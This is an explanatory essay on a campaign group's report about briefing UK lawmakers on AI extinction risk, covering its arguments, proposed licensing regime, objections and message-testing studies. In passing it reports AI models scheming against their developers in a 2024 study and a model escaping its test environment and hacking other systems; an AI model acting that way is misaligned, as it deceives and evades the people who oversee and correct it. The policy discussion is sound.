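# ControlAI's report on briefing more than 70 UK lawmakers about the extinction risk from AI

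## The report, the campaign and the lawmakers it reached

In May 2025 a policy advisor at the campaign group ControlAI published an account of her meetings with more than 70 UK lawmakers about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. She posted it under her username on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) describes how lawmakers received the briefings and offers advice to other advocates. It also reports that one in three of the lawmakers had publicly backed ControlAI's campaign.

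The post went up on LessWrong on 27 May 2025, and the same text is on ControlAI's site under the author's full name, Leticia García Martínez. Its LessWrong vote score reached 485 within about five months. In the comments, a university teacher of rhetoric asked to set it as reading, and a reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, wrote that his group was seriously considering trying the same approach in France. Most of these readers already cared about AI risk, so the votes suggest interest among advocates but don't verify the report's accuracy.

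### ControlAI and its plan

ControlAI is a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. ControlAI (2026) says its mission is to avert the extinction risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks, though the term has no agreed legal or technical definition. According to lgonza's 2026 assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the group had fewer than 15 staff in its first year or so of this work, and only about three of them briefed UK politicians. The assessment declares a conflict of interest, as its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found.

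The first step in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance on those policies. ControlAI piloted this approach with UK lawmakers and dates the start of its systematic briefings to November 2024.

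ControlAI asks the lawmakers it briefs to take a stance in order to build what García called "common knowledge" of AI risks. ControlAI explained in reply to a reader that the term means people know about the risk and also know that other people know. An MP who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for as long as she thinks her colleagues would find the idea absurd. Seventy MPs briefed behind closed doors could all keep quiet for that same reason. A public list of names lets each of them see that others are worried too.

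ControlAI hopes that greater awareness of the danger from superintelligence will lead to national laws, and then to an international agreement modelled on the treaties that restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. It says awareness has to come first because governments will not make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until they are convinced it is dangerous.

### What supporters put their names to

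ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the lawmakers back, is four sentences long. The signatories first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then say that specialised AI, such as AI for science and medicine, benefits growth, innovation and public services. They also say, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, they say that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks if it keeps its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

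The statement mentions extinction only in its first sentence, which reports what other people have said. In their own name, lawmakers assert that superintelligence would harm security and that the government should regulate. García was careful to say in her summary that supporters "acknowledged the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk. A lawmaker could sign while thinking extinction rather unlikely. Even so, signatories put their names to a public text that mentions extinction in its opening line, and García recalled that people told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would ever support such strong language. Press coverage has sometimes emphasised the security claim instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, presented the campaign as a push for the government to recognise superintelligence as such a threat.

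The last sentence refers to a promise that the Labour Party made before it won the 2024 general election. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that Labour had since repeatedly delayed its AI bill while it pursued economic growth. The UK had no comprehensive AI law at the time. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested companies' models before release but had no authority to require changes.

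The wording of the UK statement appears not to have changed. Perrigo's article of 6 February 2025, when 16 lawmakers had signed, quotes the second, third and fourth sentences, which match the text on ControlAI's site in May 2026 word for word. The full version that lgonza reproduced that month also matches. Perrigo did not quote the opening sentence, but García's summary of May 2025 is consistent with it. The lawmakers she briefed and those who signed a year later therefore appear to have agreed to the same thing. Unlike the UK statement, ControlAI's stronger *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

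### The expert statement of 2023

The opening sentence is based on the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement's force comes from its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader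 of Meta had signed. The release describes Hinton and Bengio as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. ControlAI's version refers to "Nobel Prize winners" because Hinton and Hassabis won Nobel Prizes in 2024, after the release came out.

The Center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Like ControlAI, it wrote of creating "common knowledge", in its case about how many experts took those risks seriously. ControlAI applied the same approach to legislators, which had little precedent. In a search that was not exhaustive, lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began.

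The 2023 sentence has famous signatories but little detail. It gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen, and proposes no law. It also does not mention superintelligence. ControlAI itself moved from AI in general to superintelligent systems, and from there to binding regulation.

### The regulation ControlAI wanted in 2025

When a commenter asked what binding regulation ControlAI was proposing, García described an independent regulator, three kinds of licence and a list of prohibited AI behaviours. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the same period, proposes turning the AI Security Institute into the regulator, with a board that could order the shutdown of a model.

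Two of the licences depend on measures of computing. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP used in training measures how much calculation went into a model, however long the training took. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how much calculation a computer or data centre can do each second.

A developer would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models above the same threshold are presumed to carry "systemic risk". Licence applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.

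The compute licence would apply to cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, as banks do. The threshold is low enough that about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their advertised peak speed, can cross it. A facility running at exactly 10^17 FLOP/s would need a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so a company that wanted to train a licensed model in a few months would need a much larger one. The rule would therefore reach many data centres with no part in training the most advanced models.

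The third licence, for applications, would cover developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

The prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. García listed four kinds of prohibited system: those that are superintelligent, those for which nobody can make a robust safety case, those that access external networks, and those that improve themselves. Read literally, the third item would outlaw any AI agent that browses the web. The brief is narrower on this point. It would forbid AI systems from escaping the environment their developers assign them, and would forbid authorised access to outside systems only where the regulator judged the extent of that access unsafe.

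The proposal thus included a ban on superintelligence from early on, but as one of a licensing body's powers. ControlAI has since put the ban first. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK outright, and the version that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026 would create criminal offences to back the ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Signing the campaign statement did not mean endorsing either scheme, because the statement does not mention a licence, a threshold or a ban.

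### The lawmakers

The UK Parliament at Westminster has two chambers. Voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons (MPs), and the government depends on a majority there. Members of the House of Lords (peers) are unelected. They can revise and delay most bills but can seldom stop one that the Commons wants. The Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly are also elected. These devolved legislatures make law on matters such as health and education, while national security stays with Westminster.

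Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 parliamentarians from across the parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and just under a third sat in the devolved legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff alone. Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI led most of them.

She met about 25 MPs, or roughly one in 26 members of the House of Commons. Nearly a third of the lawmakers she met would have had no vote on the bill ControlAI wanted, because it would have to pass at Westminster. A member of the Scottish Parliament who backs the statement adds public support, which contributes to common knowledge, but cannot vote for the bill in the Commons.

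García first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI and later wrote to others she had no connection to. She met only those who agreed, so they were not a random sample of lawmakers.

### What they knew, and who helped them

García estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were "only somewhat familiar with AI". Most of their experience came from occasionally using chatbots such as ChatGPT for simple tasks like help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few followed the wider debate. In a reply to a commenter, she added that a lawmaker's background, such as a technical education or earlier work on regulation like the EU's data protection law, affected the conversation more than whether they were Labour or Conservative.

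She attributed much of this to a shortage of staff. By her account, an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, while peers often have fewer and some have none. Offices this small can rarely spare someone to study AI, and most of the staff she spoke to told her they wanted to learn more but lacked the time.

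The percentages are one advocate's impressions, and she describes no questionnaire or scale. Among 70 people, the gap between 80% and 85% is three or four lawmakers, so the range looks more exact than an impression can be. She also worked for a group whose plan assumes that lawmakers lack information. The way she found people could have skewed the figure in either direction. Those interested in AI probably knew more than their colleagues, while others may have accepted a briefing because they knew little. Her broader finding, that few of these lawmakers were up to date on AI, does not depend on the exact number and is easy to believe given how small their offices are.

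Several lawmakers and staff, especially in MPs' offices, told García that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear from an organisation working on the risks. She did not say how many firms or meetings were involved, and the numbers cannot be checked in public records because MPs, unlike ministers, do not have to disclose such meetings. In ministers' disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI with industry or its supporters across the government. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. These figures cover access to ministers, though, and most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs are backbenchers or members of the Lords.

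## The arguments García used and how lawmakers answered them

García's main advice about argument was to begin with other people's warnings. An advocate who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?" and must then defend the claim herself. García thought a policy advisor at a campaign group lacked the authority to do this convincingly. The advocate would also have to talk about AI systems escaping containment before explaining anything about how they work.

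García opened with the 2023 expert statement and showed lawmakers the list of signatories. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were, pointed out the heads of the AI companies, and let the lawmakers read. Some remarked that Bill Gates was on the list. Others were surprised, even uncomfortable, that the people building the technology had signed, and García told them she had felt the same. She then said she had asked herself what was driving the concern, and went on to explain how companies develop advanced AI.

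A lawmaker cannot establish in 45 minutes whether AI could kill everyone, but she can easily check this opening's claim that Hinton and Sam Altman signed a sentence about it. The argument then relies on the credibility of people she recognises. Their signatures show that serious people hold the concern, but a list of signatories leaves out any experts who disagree. García used the names to get lawmakers to listen to the explanation that followed, which seems fair.

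The choice of names may matter a good deal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes US focus groups in which participants turned a dial to rate messages as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with a real incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. The new script was much more persuasive, but it had changed in other ways too, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The July script also cited only company bosses, while García could also cite scientists.

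### Ministers, polls and newspapers

García could quote the government on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio led. Labour MPs could hardly dismiss the worry as fringe when a minister from their own party had voiced it, but Kyle's speech did not commit anyone to a law. García also acknowledged to a reader that the government was more focused on economic growth and public services, and that loss of control was not central to its message.

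She used polls to show that voters cared. In a survey that ControlAI ran with the polling company YouGov, 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The sample was 2,344 adults, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. Only 9% trusted tech chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, yet her pitch relied partly on those executives' signatures.

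Other polling has found much the same as ControlAI's own poll, which deserves some suspicion because it comes from a campaign group. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed UK adults for *UK Compass* in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774. They found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. When the survey asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies, they still favoured regulation by between three and seven to one on the four with the clearest results.

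It is less certain that voters care enough to reward an MP for acting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in five countries, including the UK, in which people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Politicians have less reason to act on a view that voters hold but seldom think about. García could use the poll to reassure an MP that backing regulation would not be unpopular, but not to show that it would win votes.

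García also brought press articles to meetings, and more often than not the lawmaker asked to keep them. Her examples included a report in *The Times* on ChatGPT "scheming" and a *Newsweek* opinion piece on human extinction. Others covered different dangers, such as cyber attacks and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The articles showed that newspapers took AI risk seriously, but they were weaker evidence that the public did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the much-publicised statement of 2023.

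### "Grown, not built"

García noticed that some lawmakers assumed engineers program everything an AI system does. If that were true, loss of control would make little sense, because an engineer could find and rewrite the faulty line. She answered that "AI is grown, not built," a phrase from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works. Developers make a modern AI system by feeding large amounts of data to a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the resulting abilities into the code, and reading the numbers reveals little about why the system does what it does. García quoted Amodei's remark that people understood perhaps 3% of how these systems work. The figure was an offhand guess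 in a podcast, though Amodei heads a company that makes such systems.

The word "grown" slightly understates developers' control, since they choose the data, the network's design and the behaviour that training rewards. But it does convey the point that matters for regulation, that developers can build a system without being able to predict everything it will do. García concluded from this that the law should cover how companies develop AI as well as how people use it.

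A lawmaker could accept all of this and still doubt that AI threatens humanity, since many poorly understood things are harmless. The argument for extinction risk also requires AI systems to be capable enough to resist correction and to have some reason to do so. García partly addressed this by telling lawmakers that companies were building agents, which act with little human instruction, as well as tools. She also showed them a 2024 study in which AI models sometimes schemed against their developers' intentions in tests.

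García valued short phrases partly because MPs who sign a statement will face questions from colleagues and constituents. They can repeat "grown, not built" more easily than an explanation of neural networks.

### The comparison with other dangerous industries

García also asked why AI should escape the rules that other dangerous industries follow. She set the argument out in three steps:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
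2. Those industries have to meet strict safety standards.
3. AI should therefore have to meet strict safety standards too.

García noted that engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She found that lawmakers usually understood the point, but she warned other advocates that a meeting could easily drift into a discussion of bridges.

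Few people would dispute the second step, so the argument depends on the first. Governments demand proof of safety in these industries because failure can kill people who never agreed to the risk, and because experts know how to test for failure in advance. A lawmaker who doubts that AI is dangerous will also doubt that it resembles an aircraft, so the comparison cannot persuade her. It is more useful with someone who already accepts the danger and wants to know how to respond.

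AI differs most from other technologies in how it can be tested. A bridge engineer knows the loads and how steel behaves under them, but nobody has an equivalent theory for neural networks. Drugs are a closer comparison, since regulators can approve a medicine based on trials even when its makers do not fully understand how it works. But a trial tests a drug for a stated use on a limited number of volunteers. A general-purpose AI system has no single use, and one capable of escaping control might do its damage during the test.

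In one of the *UK Compass* focus groups, a senior engineer at a technology firm thought aviation was a better model for AI than financial auditing. He wanted specific tests, public reporting of incidents and the withdrawal of systems after verified harm. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes. The same approach could work well for AI harms that people survive, but nobody would be left to study an extinction.

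A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, offers a more fitting precedent. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence. This weakens García's comparison with bridges, because AI developers cannot yet offer the kind of proof that bridge builders can. It also strengthens the case for caution, since an engineer who could not work out whether a bridge would stand would not get permission to build it. Applied strictly, that standard would amount to a ban on superintelligence for now, which may go further than some lawmakers expected.

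### Objections and replies

Some lawmakers suspected that company heads were talking up the danger to attract investment. García called this a fair concern, but replied that Hinton and Bengio had given the same warnings and that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. She added that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are just marketing, though sincere people can still be wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction drives investment at all. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed increased concern.

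A staffer told García that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She thought this view was common among people who had used AI only for simple tasks, and she tried to answer it with concrete examples of worrying behaviour. She joked that a robot doing a backflip conveyed more than any polished pitch. A backflip impresses people but has little to do with loss of control, and García admitted that examples only partly overcame such scepticism. Advocates now have better examples, such as the Hugging Face incident, which horrified many people in Engagious' focus groups, most of whom had not heard of it.

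Other lawmakers were defeatist, asking how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they could not even get videos of suicides taken off the internet. García replied that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments must act before then. She was right about timing, but the objection is also about competence, since a state that failed with social media might fail again. The public seems to share this worry, as *UK Compass* found that 80% of people distrusted the government's ability to control AI. García could have added that the two tasks differ, because anyone with a phone can upload a video, but training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which a regulator can find and inspect.

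One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!" García suggested asking whether boards always work perfectly, since most people will quickly admit they do not. This helps the conversation along but shows only that boards can fail. A stronger reason for doubt is that a board controls only one company, and its members may fear that if they stop, a less careful rival will carry on.

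García also met people who assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explained that a system could work out that its developer's intended strategy was not the best one for its own long-term goals. This is a good answer on consciousness, since a chess program can set a trap without feeling anything. But it assumes that AI systems will have long-term goals, which a lawmaker new to the subject might reasonably question.

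One reader of the report asked why it did not mention China. García replied that China did come up in meetings, and that racing to build a technology nobody understands was neither desirable nor inevitable. She was expressing a hope, and did not say what Britain should do if China keeps going. ControlAI's fuller answer is an international agreement, which may appeal to some of the people who raise the objection. In Engagious' groups, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

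Another reader asked why extinction from AI deserved more attention than asteroids or weapons of mass destruction, and García did not reply. The campaign statement does not depend on the answer, because the experts it cites called AI risk "a global priority" alongside others, but an MP with three staff still has to choose what to spend time on. García could have cited a survey of machine learning researchers, mentioned in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That is an opinion that nobody can check the way astronomers check the path of an asteroid, but it would have given the MP a figure to compare with other risks.

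### Keeping the word "extinction"

Early on, staffers and MPs who had seen ControlAI's statement warned that no lawmaker would sign it. They all thought the word "extinction" would put people off. García found this discouraging and at times believed it. She kept the word because leading experts used it to describe the risk, and she did not think she knew better than them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

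She drew a rule from this in 2026. When she receives feedback, she first asks how many people it comes from, then how much the point matters to her. She will change a minor detail on little evidence, especially if keeping it could do harm, but wants far more evidence before she gives up a core message.

The first half of the rule is sound, and there was another reason to discount the early advice. The staffers and MPs were predicting what other people would do, which is harder than reporting what they would do themselves. The second half is riskier, because an advocate who demands more evidence the more she cares about a message will be slowest to correct the mistakes she cares about most. Lawmakers did sign, so the advisers who said nobody would were wrong. But we can't tell whether a milder text would have attracted more names, because ControlAI never tried one alongside it. García also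 had a reason for keeping the word that did not depend on numbers, since she believed advocates owe lawmakers the truth as they see it.

### Tests of AI-risk messages

García's testimony is good evidence of which objections came up and how she dealt with them, but much weaker evidence of what persuaded anyone. She did not compare different versions of the pitch, her listeners had all agreed to meet her, and she judged her own work. She knew that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she paid more attention to whether they signed or offered introductions. But a lawmaker who signed had seen the list of names, the polls and the articles in one sitting, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. lgonza's assessment does not help, because it compares ControlAI with other campaigns rather than comparing different pitches.

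A fair test would present the claim with the list of signatories to some lawmakers, chosen at random, and the claim alone to the rest. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The controlled tests of AI-risk messages from 2025 and 2026 used members of the public.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the best of these studies, three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale, and no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent sign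 that the headlines made people care less about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely.

This somewhat supports García's belief that people can take in a message about extinction, but the effect is modest and comes from a few headlines rather than a conversation. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also a much smaller commitment than signing a public statement.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles on catastrophic AI risks. After reading, they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result on loss of control, the subject closest to García's pitch, was inconclusive. This part of the study had no comparison group, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after,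 so it is weaker evidence than the paper's main experiments.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages to learn what would move ordinary people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. The ranking shows only which messages people prefer, so someone who cares most about jobs may still find a warning about extinction persuasive.

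The British evidence is similar. *UK Compass* played five recorded messages to its survey sample, who rated them from 0 to 100 as they listened. The message about "runaway risks" from AI finished at 66.1, the lowest of the five, while one calling for an independent regulator reached 72.2. People in the focus groups were blunter, and one called the idea "scaremongering". But the runaway message gained ground when listeners rated it again after time to think, and by then the message about innovation and growth had the lowest score. García had 45 minutes with each lawmaker and could answer questions, so her audience had far more time to think than people rating a recording as it played.

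The closest evidence on lawmakers themselves comes from a survey for Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's report on how to win the argument for AI. Pollsters asked 102 MPs which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first with 31%, followed by the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict (29%), and then job losses (17%). The second argument is close to ControlAI's, but Teneo's summary of it does not mention extinction. However, these MPs were guessing about their colleagues, and the advisers who told García that nobody would sign were also guessing.

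## García's advice to advocates and what she changed later

García also gave advice on getting meetings with lawmakers and running them. Her early search for parliamentarians interested in AI helped, but it was slow and reached few people. Emailing lawmakers without any prior connection costs little, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She thought many valued the briefing because their offices were so short of staff. García did not report how many emails she sent, so other advocates cannot tell how many it takes to get a meeting.

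García told advocates to follow up "relentlessly" but kindly, and never to scold anyone for a late reply. Parliamentarians receive so much mail that silence may only mean a message arrived on a busy day. She wrote that nobody had been angry with her for following up and that some had thanked her. The thanks are encouraging, but parliamentarians are so polite that others may have been annoyed without showing it.

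At the end of each meeting, García tries to ask whether a colleague might be interested. If she has trouble reaching that person, she asks for an introduction. She also got some meetings by greeting people by name when she ran into them in the lobby.

### Improving the pitch

García recommended keeping about 80% of the pitch the same and using the other 20% to try new arguments and examples. She advised against building the pitch around current news, such as the UK's refusal to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit, because such topics soon pass. The 80/20 rule is sensible, but it makes it slow to learn which changes help. With about 70 meetings and one in three lawmakers signing on as supporters, three or four extra supporters gained by using a new example would be hard to tell from luck.

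García preferred to test new material on staffers, because a failed argument does less harm with them than with an MP. Staffers have to condense what they hear for their MP, so they ask more questions and admit when they don't understand something. They are good judges of whether an explanation is clear, though some had wrongly predicted that no lawmaker would sign the statement.

García left out most technical detail and replaced terms such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions so that lawmakers could easily repeat the pitch. She pointed out that supporters can't just answer "It was a compelling pitch from nice people" when they have to explain their position.

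García advised advocates to state the extinction concern openly because doing so is honest. ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, add a practical reason in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They expect governments that are only vaguely worried about AI to settle for half-measures, because a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages.

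A critic on LessWrong has accused ControlAI's leadership of deliberately conflating extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replied with a list of articles, interviews and testimony since 2023 in which he and his colleagues discussed extinction, and asked for examples of wrongdoing. ControlAI did run a campaign against deepfakes before it narrowed its focus in late 2024. But García's briefings came later, and the statement she showed lawmakers mentions extinction in its first line, so the accusation doesn't fit this part of ControlAI's work well.

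### Politeness is not agreement

García advised advocates to judge meetings by what lawmakers do, since politeness can hide what they think. She counted signatures, introductions and offers to sponsor an event in Parliament.

This may be her most useful advice, because an advocate who believes in the cause will easily mistake courtesy for interest. A public signature is stronger evidence than an introduction, though, because it invites questions from colleagues and voters, whereas an introduction takes a lawmaker little effort and can be a polite way to end a conversation. García also watched for when lawmakers wrote something down, which she thought often showed interest. By her own standard that is weak evidence, since people also write down claims they doubt.

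### What the 2026 sequel added

García published a sequel in 2026, after giving more than 140 briefings. She still considered the 2025 report the core of her advice. Several of the sequel's new lessons are about what an advocate should do once a lawmaker accepts that there is a problem.

One parliamentarian interrupted García mid-explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home very aware of the danger and still not know what to do. An MP who hears that a town needs more buses has a fair idea of whom to press, but superintelligence can seem too large and distant for one person to affect. García now brings up possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

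ControlAI also began to measure what lawmakers did beyond signing. It counts speeches, articles, interviews and other public declarations in which a lawmaker it has briefed mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. According to Miotti and colleagues, a speech about AI and jobs would not count. This restriction keeps staff from drifting to easier subjects. But the measure doesn't show whether the lawmaker would have spoken anyway.

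García also advised deciding in advance which parts of a policy to give up. She compared a policy to a building, in which some parts hold up the roof and others are decoration. Someone who wants a price on carbon might prefer a tax to a system of tradable permits, but if either would work, they can concede the point to win support. The ban on superintelligence is clearly the part ControlAI can't give up. ControlAI says it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk in place, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. The exact computing threshold for a licence looks easier to concede.

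García now also accepts coffee when lawmakers offer it. Before one short meeting, an MP who was already late offered to fetch drinks, and she declined because the queue was long. Her colleague asked for a coffee, and García spent the next five minutes wishing the colleague had declined too. The colleague later explained that visitors who only have time for their talking points look as though they want to make a sale and leave. García had already advised people in 2025 to let lawmakers talk about their own concerns, but the sequel put more weight on relationships that last beyond one meeting.

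### Talking to different parties

Before her first briefing, García would have expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel quite different. In the sequel she repeated that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party, and gave further examples, including having a child who works in technology or an interest in other problems that require cooperation, such as environmental ones. Even seniority sometimes affected a meeting more than party did.

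Her advice was therefore to give every party the same message. An advocate who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour another will lose the trust of both once they notice. This is good advice for staying honest, but the split between liberals and conservatives in Engagious' focus groups suggests that the same words may not persuade everyone equally.

García's finding also covers only how meetings felt with people who had agreed to meet her. A lawmaker's party could still affect whether they accept an invitation or sign. It clearly affected signing in Canada, where ControlAI lists the MP Martin Champoux as a supporter "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a Quebec party.

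### An earlier attempt in Washington

Before García, Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with staff in the US Congress in May and June 2023, which he and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He was working at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its statement on extinction. The trip was his own idea, and one prominent person in AI governance told him not to go. Others worried that clumsy advocates could do harm.

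His experience was much like García's. He sent a short email to staffers who worked on technology policy, and a surprising number replied. They were busy, grateful for the chance to ask basic questions, and less sceptical about extinction than he had feared. He too warned that staffers are kind to visitors, so he looked for signs of real interest, such as introductions and requests to comment on draft work. He also agreed with García about parties, writing in a later note that people were overconfident about what Republicans or Democrats believed, since each party was split on AI. But García recommended his post to her readers, so she may have taken some of her advice from him.

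García and Orpheus differed most in how openly they talked about losing control of AI. Orpheus listed it among other dangers and rarely made it his main point, though he later said he would emphasise it more if he did the trip again. García started with extinction and kept it as her main point.

Orpheus also had no public statement for anyone to sign. Many staffers seemed sincerely worried but were glad that somebody else was working on the problem. He found about four who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. Asking for signatures would have made the others decide whether to commit publicly, although a staffer can't sign for a member of Congress.

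Staffers often asked Orpheus whether he had a draft bill, and he concluded that people take an advocate more seriously if he has one. He also wished he had brought a one-page summary from the start. García reached a similar conclusion when her parliamentarian asked what to do next. A statement is enough if a lawmaker only needs to add their name, but a lawmaker who wants to go further needs something to introduce or amend.

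### Do lawmakers need public pressure?

One reader of García's report objected that lawmakers act only when the public pressures them. If that were true, briefings would achieve little without a mass campaign.

ControlAI has also tried public pressure. It gives people an online tool for writing to their representatives, and by May 2026 its UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these emails alone with roughly 5 to 10 of the 125 UK supporters at that time, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the emails came after mid-2025, by which time García had published her first results. Nearly half of the supporters at Westminster were peers, who have no constituents.

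Most of these lawmakers signed without much public pressure, so the objection is wrong about signatures. But the estimate of 5 to 10 is rough, and emails could also help by making an office more willing to accept a briefing. *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page, gives public messages more credit. It says lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages, and it asks visitors to send more.

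The objection is stronger for laws. An MP risks far less by signing a short statement than by voting against her party or imposing limits on a profitable industry. When Friends of the Earth campaigned for the UK's Climate Change Act, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's leaders seem to accept the point, since Miotti and colleagues want to increase their mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year, given a budget of $50 million. About 2% of subscribers currently contact a lawmaker when ControlAI asks. At that rate, one appeal to the larger list would prompt about 40,000 people to do so, most of them in the United States if ControlAI recruits as it plans to.

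### Canada, the United States and Germany

Outside the UK, ControlAI's method has had the most success in Canada. Samuel Buteau, who runs its work there, held his first meeting in July 2025, and lgonza credits him with meeting 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Buteau reported that by late November 2026 he had personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament. He had given over 200 briefings, so many of these must have been repeat visits.

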